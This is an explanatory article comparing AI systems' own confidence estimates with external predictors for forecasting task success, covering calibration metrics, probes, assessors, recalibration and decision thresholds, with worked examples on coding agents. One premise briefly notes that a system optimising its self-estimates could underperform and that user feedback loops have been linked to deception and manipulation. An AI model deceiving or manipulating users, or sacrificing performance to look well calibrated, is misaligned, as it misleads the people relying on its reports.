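# Forecasting whether an AI system will succeed: its own confidence compared with external predictors

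## What it means to forecast an AI system's success

Forecasting an AI system's success means estimating how likely it is to do a particular task correctly, early enough to affect whether anyone relies on the result. The estimate can come from the system itself, since many AI systems can attach a probability to their own answers. It can also come from a person who knows the system, or from a statistical model fitted to records of where the system passed and failed. Since 2022, José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, and his collaborators have argued for building forecasters outside the system.

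A software team with a bug to fix might use a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs code with little supervision. The team wants to forecast whether the agent will succeed because a failed attempt wastes time. In *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025), a group at the AI company Answer.AI reported giving 20 tasks to Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition. Devin succeeded at 3 tasks and failed at 14, and the other 3 were inconclusive. In one failure, a team member worked through the agent's attempts at a new feature for several hours, then gave up and wrote it by hand in about 90 minutes.

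A developer can use a forecast to decide whether to hand a task to the agent. Suppose that a success saves the 90 minutes and a failure wastes three hours. If p is the probability of success, handing over the task saves time on average when p × 1.5 is greater than (1 − p) × 3, which means p must be above two thirds. A developer who puts the agent's chances at 50% would do better to write the feature without it. Cognition has released several versions of Devin since then, so the success rate is out of date, but the same kind of calculation still applies.

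The Answer.AI team had no usable estimate of p because they could find no pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed, and tasks that looked like their early successes failed. Four months later, Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) announced a partial remedy, a green, yellow or red rating of the agent's confidence that it can complete a task. The company reports that green tasks were twice as likely as red ones to end in a merged fix, one that developers accept into their code. It gives neither rate, so the figures could be 90% and 45%, or 20% and 10%. With a threshold of two thirds, the developer should hand over green tasks in the first case and no tasks in the second.

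### Systems, instances and forecasters

The base system is the AI system whose success someone wants to forecast, here the coding agent. An instance is one task, question or request given to that system, here one bug. A criterion defines success on an instance, such as the fix passing a set of tests. In the simplest case, the outcome is yes or no.

Benchmarks usually report an average over many instances. Imagine two agents that each fix 60 out of 100 bugs. Agent X fixes every bug confined to a single file and no others, while agent Y's failures follow no pattern that anyone can find. The team can rely on agent X to fix single-file bugs, but can only estimate a 60% chance that agent Y will fix any given bug.

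Zhou, Moreno-Casares and colleagues (2023) build their argument in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* on this difference. They call the conditions under which a system can be expected to work its "validity envelope", and argue that an unreliable system can still be useful if its users can tell where the envelope ends. They would sometimes accept lower accuracy in return for more predictability. In the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition in which AI agents solve navigation tasks, Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable, so a comparison on both qualities could favour Juohmaru. They acknowledge that predictability has no value by itself, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

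There are three kinds of forecaster. One is a person who forecasts from experience, such as a developer who reads a bug report and decides that the agent will not be able to fix the bug. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites evidence that people who predict a language model's performance from earlier interactions tend to overestimate it, particularly with larger models and when the stakes are high.

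The base system can also supply the forecast, which is self-estimation. Devin's colours are an example, at least as Cognition presents them.

An external predictor is a separate model or rule that forecasts how the base system will do. It can be a crude rule, such as the one in Cognition's documentation that Devin can most likely do a task if it would take the user three hours or less. It can also be a model trained on thousands of test results.

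The timing of a forecast matters as much as its source. A forecast made before the run can use only what is knowable without the base system's output on that instance, while a forecast made after the run can also use the output. Zhou and colleagues call these "anticipative" and "reactive" forecasts, and note that judging is easier with the output in hand. But by then someone has paid for the run, and a robot that misunderstood an order may already have caused damage. Any of the three forecasters can work at either time. A developer who reads a finished fix before merging it and a filter that screens a chatbot's replies are both forecasting after the run. Cognition lets users have its AI system rate a whole list of reported bugs before any working session starts, which is self-estimation before the run.

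Neither kind of forecast may use the correct answer. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) points out that nobody has that answer in practice, since anyone who did would not need to ask the system.

Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text before they reply, so it can be unclear whether a forecast comes before or after the attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) wanted forecasts made before the model attempted short coding tasks. They set the reasoning budget to zero because a reasoning model could otherwise solve such a task entirely in its hidden reasoning and only then give a probability.

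### Measuring a forecast

Suppose the team gives its agent 100 bugs and the agent fixes 60. Two forecasters have each assigned every bug a probability of success in advance. Forecaster A gave every bug 0.60. Forecaster B gave 0.95 to the 60 bugs that the agent fixed and 0.85 to the 40 that it did not.

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed success rates. Of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success, about 80% should succeed. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, since it gave a set of tasks a 60% chance and 60% of them succeeded. Forecaster B is badly calibrated, since it gave the agent an 85% chance of fixing each of 40 bugs and the agent fixed none of them.

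*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) defines the calibration gap as the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy. B's mean forecast is 0.91 and the success rate is 0.60, so its gap is 0.31. Barkan and colleagues use the signed difference, which they call overconfidence.

A difference of means can hide errors that cancel out, with some forecasts too high and others too low. Expected calibration error (ECE) partly avoids this. It groups forecasts of similar confidence, finds the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. B has 60 forecasts with a gap of 0.05 and 40 with a gap of 0.85, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37. If the groups were wide enough to put 0.85 and 0.95 together, the same forecasts would have an ECE of 0.31. ECE figures from papers that group forecasts differently are only roughly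 comparable.

Discrimination is how well a forecast ranks successes above failures. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The example contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a success and a failure. B gives the success a higher forecast in every pair, so its AUROC is 1. A gives both the same forecast in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Because only the order counts, B's AUROC would still be 1 if it had given 0.02 to the successes and 0.01 to the failures.

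The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. For A it is 0.6 × 0.40² + 0.4 × 0.60² = 0.24. For B it is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.85², or about 0.29. By this measure A is the better forecaster, even though it gives every bug the same forecast.

Recalibration, which adjusts a forecaster's probabilities with a formula fitted to past outcomes, reverses that order. B's earlier forecasts of 0.95 were followed by success and those of 0.85 by failure, so a formula fitted to that record would replace 0.95 with 1 and 0.85 with 0. If the pattern holds for new bugs, B's Brier score falls to zero.

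No formula does anything similar for A. A always forecasts 0.60, so a formula could only replace that with another constant, and 0.60 is already the best constant for these tasks.

This is because the Brier score is the sum of two parts. The first is miscalibration, the squared gap between each forecast value and the success rate of the tasks that received it. The second is the mixture of successes and failures among tasks with the same forecast. B's 0.29 comes entirely from miscalibration. A's 0.24 comes entirely from mixture (0.6 × 0.4), because A gave every task the same forecast. Recalibration removes only miscalibration. To separate successes from failures within a group, a forecaster needs information about the individual bugs that its forecasts don't yet reflect.

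The difference between A and B affects how much time the team saves. A's forecast of 0.60 is below the threshold of two thirds, so the team hands over no bugs and gains nothing. B's raw forecasts are all above the threshold, so the team hands over every bug, saving 90 hours on the successes and losing 120 on the failures. With B's recalibrated forecasts, the team hands over only the 60 bugs that the agent can fix.

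| Forecaster | Calibration gap | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Net hours saved on 100 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.29 | −30 |
| B after recalibration | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +90 |

Real forecasters fall between A and B, and comparing their Brier scores across different sets of tasks can be misleading. Someone who had forecast a 3/17 chance of success for each of the 17 Answer.AI tasks with a clear result would have a Brier score of about 0.15. That looks much better than A's 0.24, but the forecast is no more informative. The score is lower only because the agent failed so often that the outcomes were less uncertain.

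A result about single instances also may not hold for whole kinds of task. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, one small language model had better calibration and discrimination on individual questions than a smaller model from the same family, but its confidence was worse at predicting which of seven capabilities it was stronger in.

### Where the question comes from

People have long attached confidence estimates to machine learning systems, but the proposal to routinely use a separate model for this is more recent. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) starts from the complaint that developers test a system on thousands of instances and then reduce the results to a few averages, which are of little use for predicting how the system will behave on a new problem.

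Hernández-Orallo and colleagues instead treat the test results as training data for a second model, the assessor. They write it as R̂(r | π, μ), an estimate of the probability of result r given a system with profile π and a problem with features μ. The profile might record the system's size, and the features might record the question's length. Training a system on the data meant for testing it is a serious error in machine learning, but here only the assessor trains on those data. They proposed that every deployed AI system should come with its own assessor.

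A later paper, *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025), tightened the definition by describing the assessor as a standalone system that predicts another system's scores and learns from many instances, possibly from several base systems at once. Such an assessor makes its forecast from the instance, before the run. *Reject Before You Run*, an early application to language models by Zhou, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, was motivated by the expense of large models. A much smaller model might pick out the requests that are not worth sending to them.

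*Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, first posted in 2023, set out a research agenda for a field based on this idea. It covers forecasts about single requests and about whole technologies years ahead, whether made by people, the AI system itself, or assessors.

*PredictaBoard* (2025) adapts a formal version from the same line of work. It defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest expected loss that any predictor in a given family can reach, where a budget of computation and information limits the family. A system's predictability therefore depends on which predictors are allowed and what they have to work with. With the Brier score as the loss, the agent's unpredictability on the 100 bugs is 0.24 if the family contains only forecasters that give every bug the same number. On the same 100 bugs, it falls to zero if the family also contains the recalibrated B.

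### The argument against self-estimation

Zhou and colleagues grant that self-estimates can be powerful predictors when they are well calibrated. Their case for looking elsewhere has five premises.

1. A system's confidence may be miscalibrated. Language models had been getting better in this respect, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, made calibration significantly worse.

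2. A system has access only to its own training data. The data of other systems may contain additional information, and an external predictor can use it. If other systems fail on a task, this one may fail too.

3. Someone has to run the system on each instance to obtain its estimate. A language model's probabilities for the successive word fragments of its answer, for example, exist only once the model has produced the answer. Any external predictor that reads the output carries the same cost, as a footnote in the paper concedes.

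4. Forecasting its own performance conflicts with the system's other aims. A system trained both to do well and to estimate how well it does may end up doing worse for the sake of better estimates. There may also be a feedback loop between the system and its user, which earlier safety research had linked to deception and manipulation.

5. A system's confidence generally covers performance only. Users may also care about safety, fairness, response time or energy consumption, and one can build a separate external predictor for each.

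The 2023 text argued against self-estimation on the grounds of calibration, cost and conflicting aims. It also said that knowing how other systems perform can improve a predictor, and that one can forecast properties such as fairness or response time, but it used these two points against self-estimation only in a table comparing the new field with neighbouring ones. A later revision brought all five points together and added the conclusion that self-estimation can be an option but is "generally less versatile" than building independent predictors. The independent predictors include human forecasters as well as trained models.

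"Less versatile" does not mean less accurate. The paper reports a comparison in which the self-estimates of four language models had slightly better Brier scores than an assessor's predictions. Only the first two premises bear directly on how good the forecasts are, and they describe different faults. B is miscalibrated, which can be corrected using a record of past outcomes. A's problem is closer to missing information, which adjusting the numbers can't supply. The premises about cost and scope could both be true even of a system that estimated its own correctness perfectly.

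## How self-estimates and external forecasts are made

How far each premise applies to a self-estimate depends on the method used to obtain it. Methods differ in whether they need a finished answer or only the question. Some work on any chatbot, while others need the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a record of which questions the model got right. External predictors differ in similar ways, and a few methods are hard to classify as either self-estimates or external predictions.

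### Self-estimates

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and these probabilities can serve as forecasts. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). If the probability of "B" is 0.8, the model's forecast that B is correct is 0.8. This method requires access to the token probabilities, which some companies withhold, but it doesn't require a record of past outcomes. The forecast arrives with the answer, so it counts as a forecast after the run, even though the run is only one letter long.

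An answer's probability is harder to use as a measure of confidence when the question is open-ended, because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked for the first US president, a model might write "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", and the two versions split the probability that a single option would have had. Longer answers make the problem worse, because the probabilities of their tokens are multiplied together. A 100-token answer in which every token had a probability of 0.99 has a probability of only 0.37 as a whole, even if all the likely alternatives mean the same thing.

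P(True) avoids the problem by turning any answer into a question with two options. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability of the "True" option. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses "yes" and "no" instead, and the forecast is the probability of "yes". Both versions need a finished answer, the token probabilities and one more short pass through the model.

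P(True) needs no past outcomes in principle, but Kadavath and colleagues found that it mostly stayed close to 50% until they added worked examples to the prompt. Writing those examples requires knowing whether the answer in each one is correct.

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of answers that agree as the forecast. The answers can differ because language models usually choose tokens partly at random. In one example prompt from Kadavath and colleagues' paper, five answers to a question about the third US president name Thomas Jefferson twice and three other presidents once each, so the forecast for Jefferson would be 0.4. Instead of counting votes, the researchers showed the model all five answers before asking for P(True) on one of them, which improved the estimates on short-answer tasks. Counting agreement requires only the text of the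 answers, but it takes several full runs. It also measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a forecast of 1.

The simplest way to get a model's self-estimate is to ask it for a number. Xiao and colleagues ask for the "calibrated percent probability that the answer will be correct". Anyone with access to a chatbot can do this, before or after it attempts the task, without weights, token probabilities or past outcomes. But the model generates the percentage as ordinary text, so the percentage need not match the token probabilities of the answer.

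P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a model's forecast, based on the question alone, of whether it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had to train models to produce it. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added a small extra output, called a value head, and trained it together with the rest of the model so that its value at the end of the question approached the share of correct answers, here two thirds. P(IK) therefore requires access to the model's weights and a large set of graded answers in advance. Once trained, the model only has to read a new question to make a forecast.

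The name P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", can mislead, because a score can forecast success well while measuring knowledge badly. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking a model for a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three quarters of those integers are composite, so a model that picked one at random would get a P(IK) of about 0.75 without knowing what "composite" means.

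A probe also learns from graded answers, but it leaves the model unchanged. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, the hidden state. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used these numbers to forecast whether a small open model, Qwen3-4B, would write correct code:

1. Give the model 444 programming tasks and save the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, a list of 2,560 numbers.
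2. Let the model write its code, run the unit tests, and label each task as a pass or a fail.
3. On 80% of the tasks, compress the lists and fit a logistic regression, which adds up the numbers with learned weights and turns the sum into a probability.
4. Test the forecasts on the other 20%, and repeat with 50 random splits.

For a new task, the forecast is ready before the model has written any code. The probe's AUROC was 0.88. A forecast from prompt length alone reached 0.66, so some of the probe's performance might have come from length. Di Cicco removed the part of each hidden number that a linear function of prompt length could explain, and the AUROC fell only to 0.84.

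Anyone training a probe also has to decide what counts as success. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes for several definitions. Under greedy decoding, the model produces one answer by always taking its most probable next token. Under majority voting, it answers several times and only the most common answer counts. Under pass@K, it succeeds if any of K answers is right. If a model gets a question right in 40% of independent attempts, its chance of success under pass@5 is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92. A probe trained on pass@5 would therefore give a forecast that is far too high for a user who plans to take the first answer.

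### External predictors

An assessor learns from a table of test results. In *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, each row contains the features of an instance, the features of a system, and the system's score on that instance. To test the assessor fairly, its developers have to keep some instances out of the training rows for every system. Otherwise, it could learn from one system's failure that an instance is hard, and then appear to predict another system's failure on the same instance.

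The features can be simple. Zhou and colleagues describe an assessor for tasks in which a language model reformats messy data. The assessor is a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Its inputs are basic properties of the request, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the model's size and architecture.

A developer can also use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. The assessor can also be a language model. Xiao and colleagues trained one on about 10,000 graded examples to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a named model would respond correctly to a prompt.

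An assessor doesn't need the base system's weights, but it needs a record of the system's outcomes on many instances. P(IK) and probes also need such a record.

One assessor can serve many systems if its inputs identify the system, as they do in the original formula of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues trained a single predictor on the pooled records of eight language models, with the model's name in every example. Such a predictor can learn which questions most models get wrong, and it can use the names to learn exceptions, such as a model that is weak overall but good at law. Their main version also takes the finished answer as input, so it forecasts after the run, and only the version given just the question and the model's name is an assessor.

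The developer must also choose the score that the assessor learns to predict. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* uses the example of a model that estimates household energy consumption. To predict each estimate's squared error, the developer could train an assessor on squared errors. The developer could instead train it on a logistic error, which levels off for very large errors, and convert its predictions into squared errors.

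With one common type of assessor, the indirect route ranked the errors better on at least eight of ten datasets. The paper suggests this is because a few huge errors carry too much weight when training on squared errors. The base systems were all small tree-based models working on tables of data, so the result may not carry over to language models. The indirect route is also not directly useful when the outcome is pass or fail, because converting two values into two other values only relabels them.

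Item response theory takes a different approach, which comes from the design of exams. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each problem a difficulty, β. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply it to coding agents with the formula

P(success) = sigmoid(θ − β) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

An agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. If its ability is 1.2 and the difficulty is 0.5, the difference is 0.7 and the forecast is 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or about 0.67. That is just high enough for the developer with a threshold of two thirds to hand over the bug. The same agent would have a chance of about 0.27 on a task of difficulty 2.2.

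A fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best account for a table of past results. These alone can't forecast success on a new task, because its difficulty is unknown. Ge and colleagues therefore fit a second formula that predicts difficulty from an embedding of the task and a language model's ratings of features such as how much specialist knowledge the task requires.

Some external predictors estimate a new agent's ability by adding two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold, the tools and instructions that turn the model into an agent. If the model contributes 0.9 and the scaffold 0.3, the agent's estimated ability is 1.2, even if nobody has tested that combination.

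Some of the task features come from the reference solution and the tests that check it. A benchmark designer has these, but a developer with an unsolved bug would have to rely on the bug report and the existing code.

A single ability value can't show that systems have different strengths. Zhou and colleagues imagine several self-driving cars with the same average performance, 62.5%. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog. The formula above would give both cars about the same ability, and so about the same forecast for any journey.

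A profile fixes this by using a separate ability for each demand a task makes. Suppose the first car has an ability of 2 for bends and 6 for fog, and the second has 6 for bends and 2 for fog. A journey along a straight road in thick fog demands 0 for bends and 4 for fog. If a car has to meet both demands, and its chances on each are independent, its forecast is the product of the two probabilities. The first car's forecast is sigmoid(2) × sigmoid(2), or 0.78, and the second car's is sigmoid(6) × sigmoid(−2), or 0.12. The drawback is that someone who understands the domain has to choose the demands and rate the tasks on them.

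A second language model can also judge the base system's finished answer. The judge doesn't need a record of outcomes or access to the base system's weights. It relies on what it can work out about the subject and usually ignores the base system's past performance. Xiao and colleagues point out that developers train reward models, which score answers, without identifying which model wrote each answer. The same text therefore gets the same score whether it came from a strong model or a weak one.

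### Methods that fall between the two

It helps to sort the methods that combine features of self-estimates and external forecasts by whose parameters compute the forecast, whose outcomes, if any, it is based on, and whether it needs a run, meaning an attempt at the task. The table includes a plain stated percentage and an assessor for comparison.

| Method | Parameters | Outcomes | Run needed? |
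|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | Base system's | None | Only for a forecast about a finished answer |
| Probe on the hidden states of the prompt | Base system's, plus a small classifier | Usually the base system's | No |
| Second copy of the same model as reviewer | Identical to the base system's | None | Only to review partial or finished work |
| Model with its own outcome record in the prompt | Base system's | Base system's, and possibly others' | Only if the prompt includes the new answer |
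| Recalibrated self-estimate | Base system's, plus a short formula | Base system's | Same as for the original estimate |
| Assessor | Separate model's | Any system's | No |

A probe counts as self-estimation because it reads the base system's internal states, but its training labels come from outside, such as from unit tests in Di Cicco's experiment. An assessor can work in much the same way. Ge and colleagues also feed a task into a language model and fit a linear formula to the resulting list of numbers. Their method is an external predictor only because that language model is not the agent whose success they want to forecast.

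A forecast based on a system's internal states isn't necessarily about that system in particular, because the training labels can describe something else. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained some probes to predict a model's own success rate on maths problems and others to predict how difficult the same problems were for secondary school students. Both kinds read the same hidden states, but the probes predicted difficulty for students more accurately. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) in one model on labels that recorded which questions a different model could answer correctly.

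A probe can be well calibrated on tasks like those it was trained on, because logistic regression fits its probabilities to observed outcomes. P(IK), which also learns from graded answers, was often badly calibrated on new kinds of task. A probe on the prompt doesn't need the base system to attempt the task, although the system still has to read it. Developers could also train probes to predict things other than performance, such as harmful replies, if they have labels for them. A probe doesn't use other systems' results unless someone adds them as inputs.

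Some probes can make a forecast only after a run has started. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that reads a model's hidden states 48 tokens into its reasoning. Among attempts that hadn't yet stated an answer, its AUROC was 0.76. Stopping a long attempt at that point would save most of its computation.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers built on the same model as the coding agent. The reviewer estimates the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, given the information the reviewer has. Before the run, it gets the task description and can read the code but can't execute or change anything. During the run, it sees the attempt so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it sees the finished patch, which contains the agent's changes to the code.

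A reviewer with the same weights as the agent and no record of outcomes produces a self-estimate, even though it works in a separate session, perhaps with different instructions. If the agent fails because the model has wrong information about a software library, the reviewer is likely to have it too.

Kaddour and colleagues also had reviewers assess patches from other companies' models. The same procedure then gives an external judgement, since the reviewer and the author are different models. P(True) can also be either a self-estimate or an external judgement, depending on which model wrote the answer. Kadavath and colleagues note that a language model typically has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote the text in its prompt.

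If a second copy of the system gives its forecast before the run, the premise about the run doesn't apply to it. One can also ask it about things other than correctness. The premises about miscalibration and other systems' results still apply, because starting a fresh session doesn't tell the copy how often such attempts succeed.

A model can be given a record of past outcomes in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues stored questions along with a model's answers and whether each answer was right. For each new question and answer, they put the five stored examples with the most similar content in the prompt and asked for the percentage chance that the new answer was right. The forecast can then reflect past failures on similar questions without any change to the model's weights.

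Qwen3-32B forecast better when given examples from Gemma3-27B's record, but a smaller forecaster gained nothing from them. This was external prediction because the record belonged to another model. The same method becomes self-estimation if the forecaster is given its own record.

This hybrid most directly addresses the premise that a system hasn't seen other systems' results, because anyone who has those results can paste them into the prompt. If the prompt leaves out the new answer, the hybrid can also make a forecast without the run. Given a record of response times or harmful replies, it could forecast those as well as performance. Whether it corrects miscalibration depends on how well the model uses five examples, since no formula forces the percentage to match the record.

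Recalibration uses a formula. A language model computes a score for each possible token, divides the scores by a setting called temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. Suppose "True" and "False" are the only options, and the score for "True" is 5 points higher. At a temperature of 1, P(True) is sigmoid(5), or 0.99. At a temperature of 2.5, it is sigmoid(2), or 0.88. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the calibration of models trained on human preferences, on three sets of questions.

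When only percentages are available, Platt scaling does a similar job. It fits two numbers to past outcomes, one that stretches or shrinks the forecasts and one that moves them all up or down. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to forecasts from GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC of those forecasts was only 0.58. After recalibration, the reviewers were close to forecaster A, with a forecast near the average success rate of 35% for every task.

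So recalibration addresses the premise about miscalibration for tasks similar to past ones, but not most of the other premises. It gives no information about other systems, it still requires running the system if the original estimate did, and it can't turn a forecast of correctness into a forecast of safety or response time.

Doing the task well and estimating success well can conflict only when the same weights have to serve both purposes. All four hybrids avoid this conflict because none of them changes the weights of the system that does the task. Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model to produce P(IK), but even then a developer could avoid the conflict by training a copy to forecast and leaving the original to answer the questions.

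A probe depends on fewer of the premises than a reviewer or a recalibrated estimate does, but fitting one requires access to the model's hidden states, which a team that rents its coding agent from another company normally lacks. The team can still recalibrate by counting how many green, yellow and red tasks end in a merged fix. After enough tasks, it can replace each colour with the success rate measured on its own code and compare that rate with its threshold of two thirds.

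## When a system's own confidence is a good predictor

If a system's stated probability reflects everything the system has to go on, an outside forecaster can do better only by knowing more.

### What extra information is worth

Let I be the information available to a coding agent, and let p be the true probability of success given I. Someone forecasts q, also from I. With probability p the agent succeeds and the squared error is (1 − q)². Otherwise the squared error is q². The expected Brier score is therefore

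p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when q = p, so no forecast made from the same information has a lower expected score than p. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an external predictor has information J, which includes I and more. Let r be the probability of success given J. By the same formula, the expected score is r(1 − r) for forecasting r and r(1 − r) + (p − r)² for forecasting p. The external predictor's advantage is the average of (p − r)² over all tasks.

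For example, suppose an agent reads 100 bug reports and gives itself a 60% chance of fixing each bug, which is right on average. Half of the bugs are in well-tested code, and the team's records show that the agent fixes 90% of those and 30% of the others. The agent's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A forecaster who uses the records scores 0.09 on the well-tested half and 0.21 on the other, an average of 0.15. The difference is 0.09, which is 0.3², because each of the forecaster's probabilities differs from the agent's by 0.3.

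The external predictor has this advantage only if it has all of the agent's information and forecasts r accurately. If the mean squared error of its forecasts of r is more than 0.09, the agent's plain 60% is better. Often each side has information the other lacks, since the team has its records and the agent may have noticed something in the code that isn't in them. Either forecast could then be better, and the best forecast using both sets of information would be at least as good as either.

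A better forecast saves time only if it changes a decision. Suppose that, compared with not attempting the task, success gains G and failure loses L. Attempting the task pays on average when pG > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to

p > L / (G + L)

For the developer who gains 1.5 hours or loses 3, the threshold is 3 / 4.5, or two thirds. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, credit C. K. Chow with finding the optimal strategy for this kind of choice in 1970. Chow's version assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a loss of a to abstaining, so a classifier should answer when its chance of error is below a. Compared with abstaining, a right answer gains a and a wrong one loses 1 − a, so the formula above gives the same rule, with a threshold of 1 − a for the chance of being right.

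The developer hands over no bugs when relying only on the agent's 60% forecasts. With the team's records, the developer hands over the 50 bugs with a 90% chance and saves an average of 1.05 hours on each, or 52.5 hours in all. If the records had only separated the bugs into groups with 65% and 55% chances, the Brier score would still have improved slightly, but no bug would have crossed the threshold.

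The threshold also depends on when the developer decides. Suppose the figures of 1.5 and 3 hours both include an hour spent waiting for the agent. Once the agent has finished, that hour can't be recovered. Compared with discarding the fix, accepting a good one gains 2.5 hours and accepting a bad one loses 2, so the threshold falls to 2 / 4.5, or 0.44. A 50% forecast would then justify accepting the fix, although the same forecast wouldn't have justified starting the run.

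### GPT-3 and an assessor in 2022

In an early direct comparison on language models, self-estimation did better than an assessor. In *Reject Before You Run*, Zhou and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on data wrangling, which means rewriting items such as dates, names and phone numbers in a standard format. The prompts contained up to ten worked examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the target exactly.

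The self-estimate was the probability that GPT-3 assigned to its own output. The assessor was a random forest. Its inputs were details of the model and 54 yes-or-no features of each piece of text in the prompt, such as whether the text contained digits.

| GPT-3 model | Mean accuracy | Brier score, self-estimate | Brier score, assessor | AUROC, self-estimate | AUROC, assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
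| Ada (350 million parameters) | 52% | 0.122 | 0.144 | 0.908 | 0.901 |
| Babbage (1.3 billion) | 58% | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.920 | 0.914 |
| Curie (6.7 billion) | 63% | 0.108 | 0.130 | 0.934 | 0.918 |
| Davinci (175 billion) | 69% | 0.096 | 0.125 | 0.944 | 0.917 |

Both forecasters did much better than a constant forecast. The four models' mean accuracy was about 60%, so always forecasting 0.60 would have scored about 0.24.

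Most of the gap between the assessor and self-estimation came from miscalibration. On the pooled results, the assessor's score of 0.135 consisted of 0.024 for miscalibration and 0.111 for the mixture of successes and failures among tasks with the same forecast. For self-estimation, the corresponding parts were 0.005 and 0.105. Zhou and colleagues suggest that recalibration could improve the assessor considerably. If it removed all miscalibration from both forecasters, the gap would shrink from 0.025 to 0.006.

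The remaining gap depended on model size. For Ada, the assessor's mixture term was slightly lower than the self-estimates' (0.111 against 0.117), so recalibration could have put the assessor ahead. For Davinci, the largest model, it was higher (0.099 against 0.087), which means that the model's output probabilities contained information about success that the assessor's forecasts lacked.

But the comparison doesn't show that this information was available only to GPT-3, because the self-estimates came after the run and the assessor's forecasts came before it. An outsider who saw that GPT-3 had returned a date in the wrong format could also have lowered their forecast. The study would have needed an external predictor that read the output, or a self-estimate from the prompt alone, to separate the effect of who makes the forecast from the effect of when it is made.

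The assessor had its own advantage because it learned from about 194,000 graded results, while the self-estimates used none. But its inputs were yes-or-no features, which leave out most of a prompt's content.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. Zhou and colleagues note that GPT-3 was relatively well calibrated on this task, unlike language models on many other tasks. The answers were also short and had one correct form, which made output probabilities a suitable basis for forecasts. Most people now use models that have been further trained as assistants and that reason at length before answering, and both changes can make calibration worse.

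### How training creates and damages calibration

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large language models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training. The two findings are compatible because pre-training and post-training reward different things.

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of existing text. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Suppose that, in contexts the model can't tell apart, the next word is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, its average penalty is 0.61. If it gives 0.9, the average penalty rises to 0.76. The logarithmic penalty is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by matching the true frequency.

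This doesn't guarantee calibrated answers, because an answer can take many tokens and be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that pretrained models are nonetheless calibrated about the meaning of an answer, whatever its wording, as long as they answer without reasoning first. Size made little difference, and even models with up to a billion parameters were remarkably well calibrated, so a model's confidence can be a good predictor of its accuracy even when that accuracy is low.

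The same paper compares three related models with 7 billion parameters. The first had only been pretrained. The second had also learned to imitate example replies, a stage that uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining. Both were fairly well calibrated. The third was significantly miscalibrated. It had also been trained with direct preference optimisation, which rewards a model for favouring the preferred reply in each pair but does not require the model's probabilities to match success rates.

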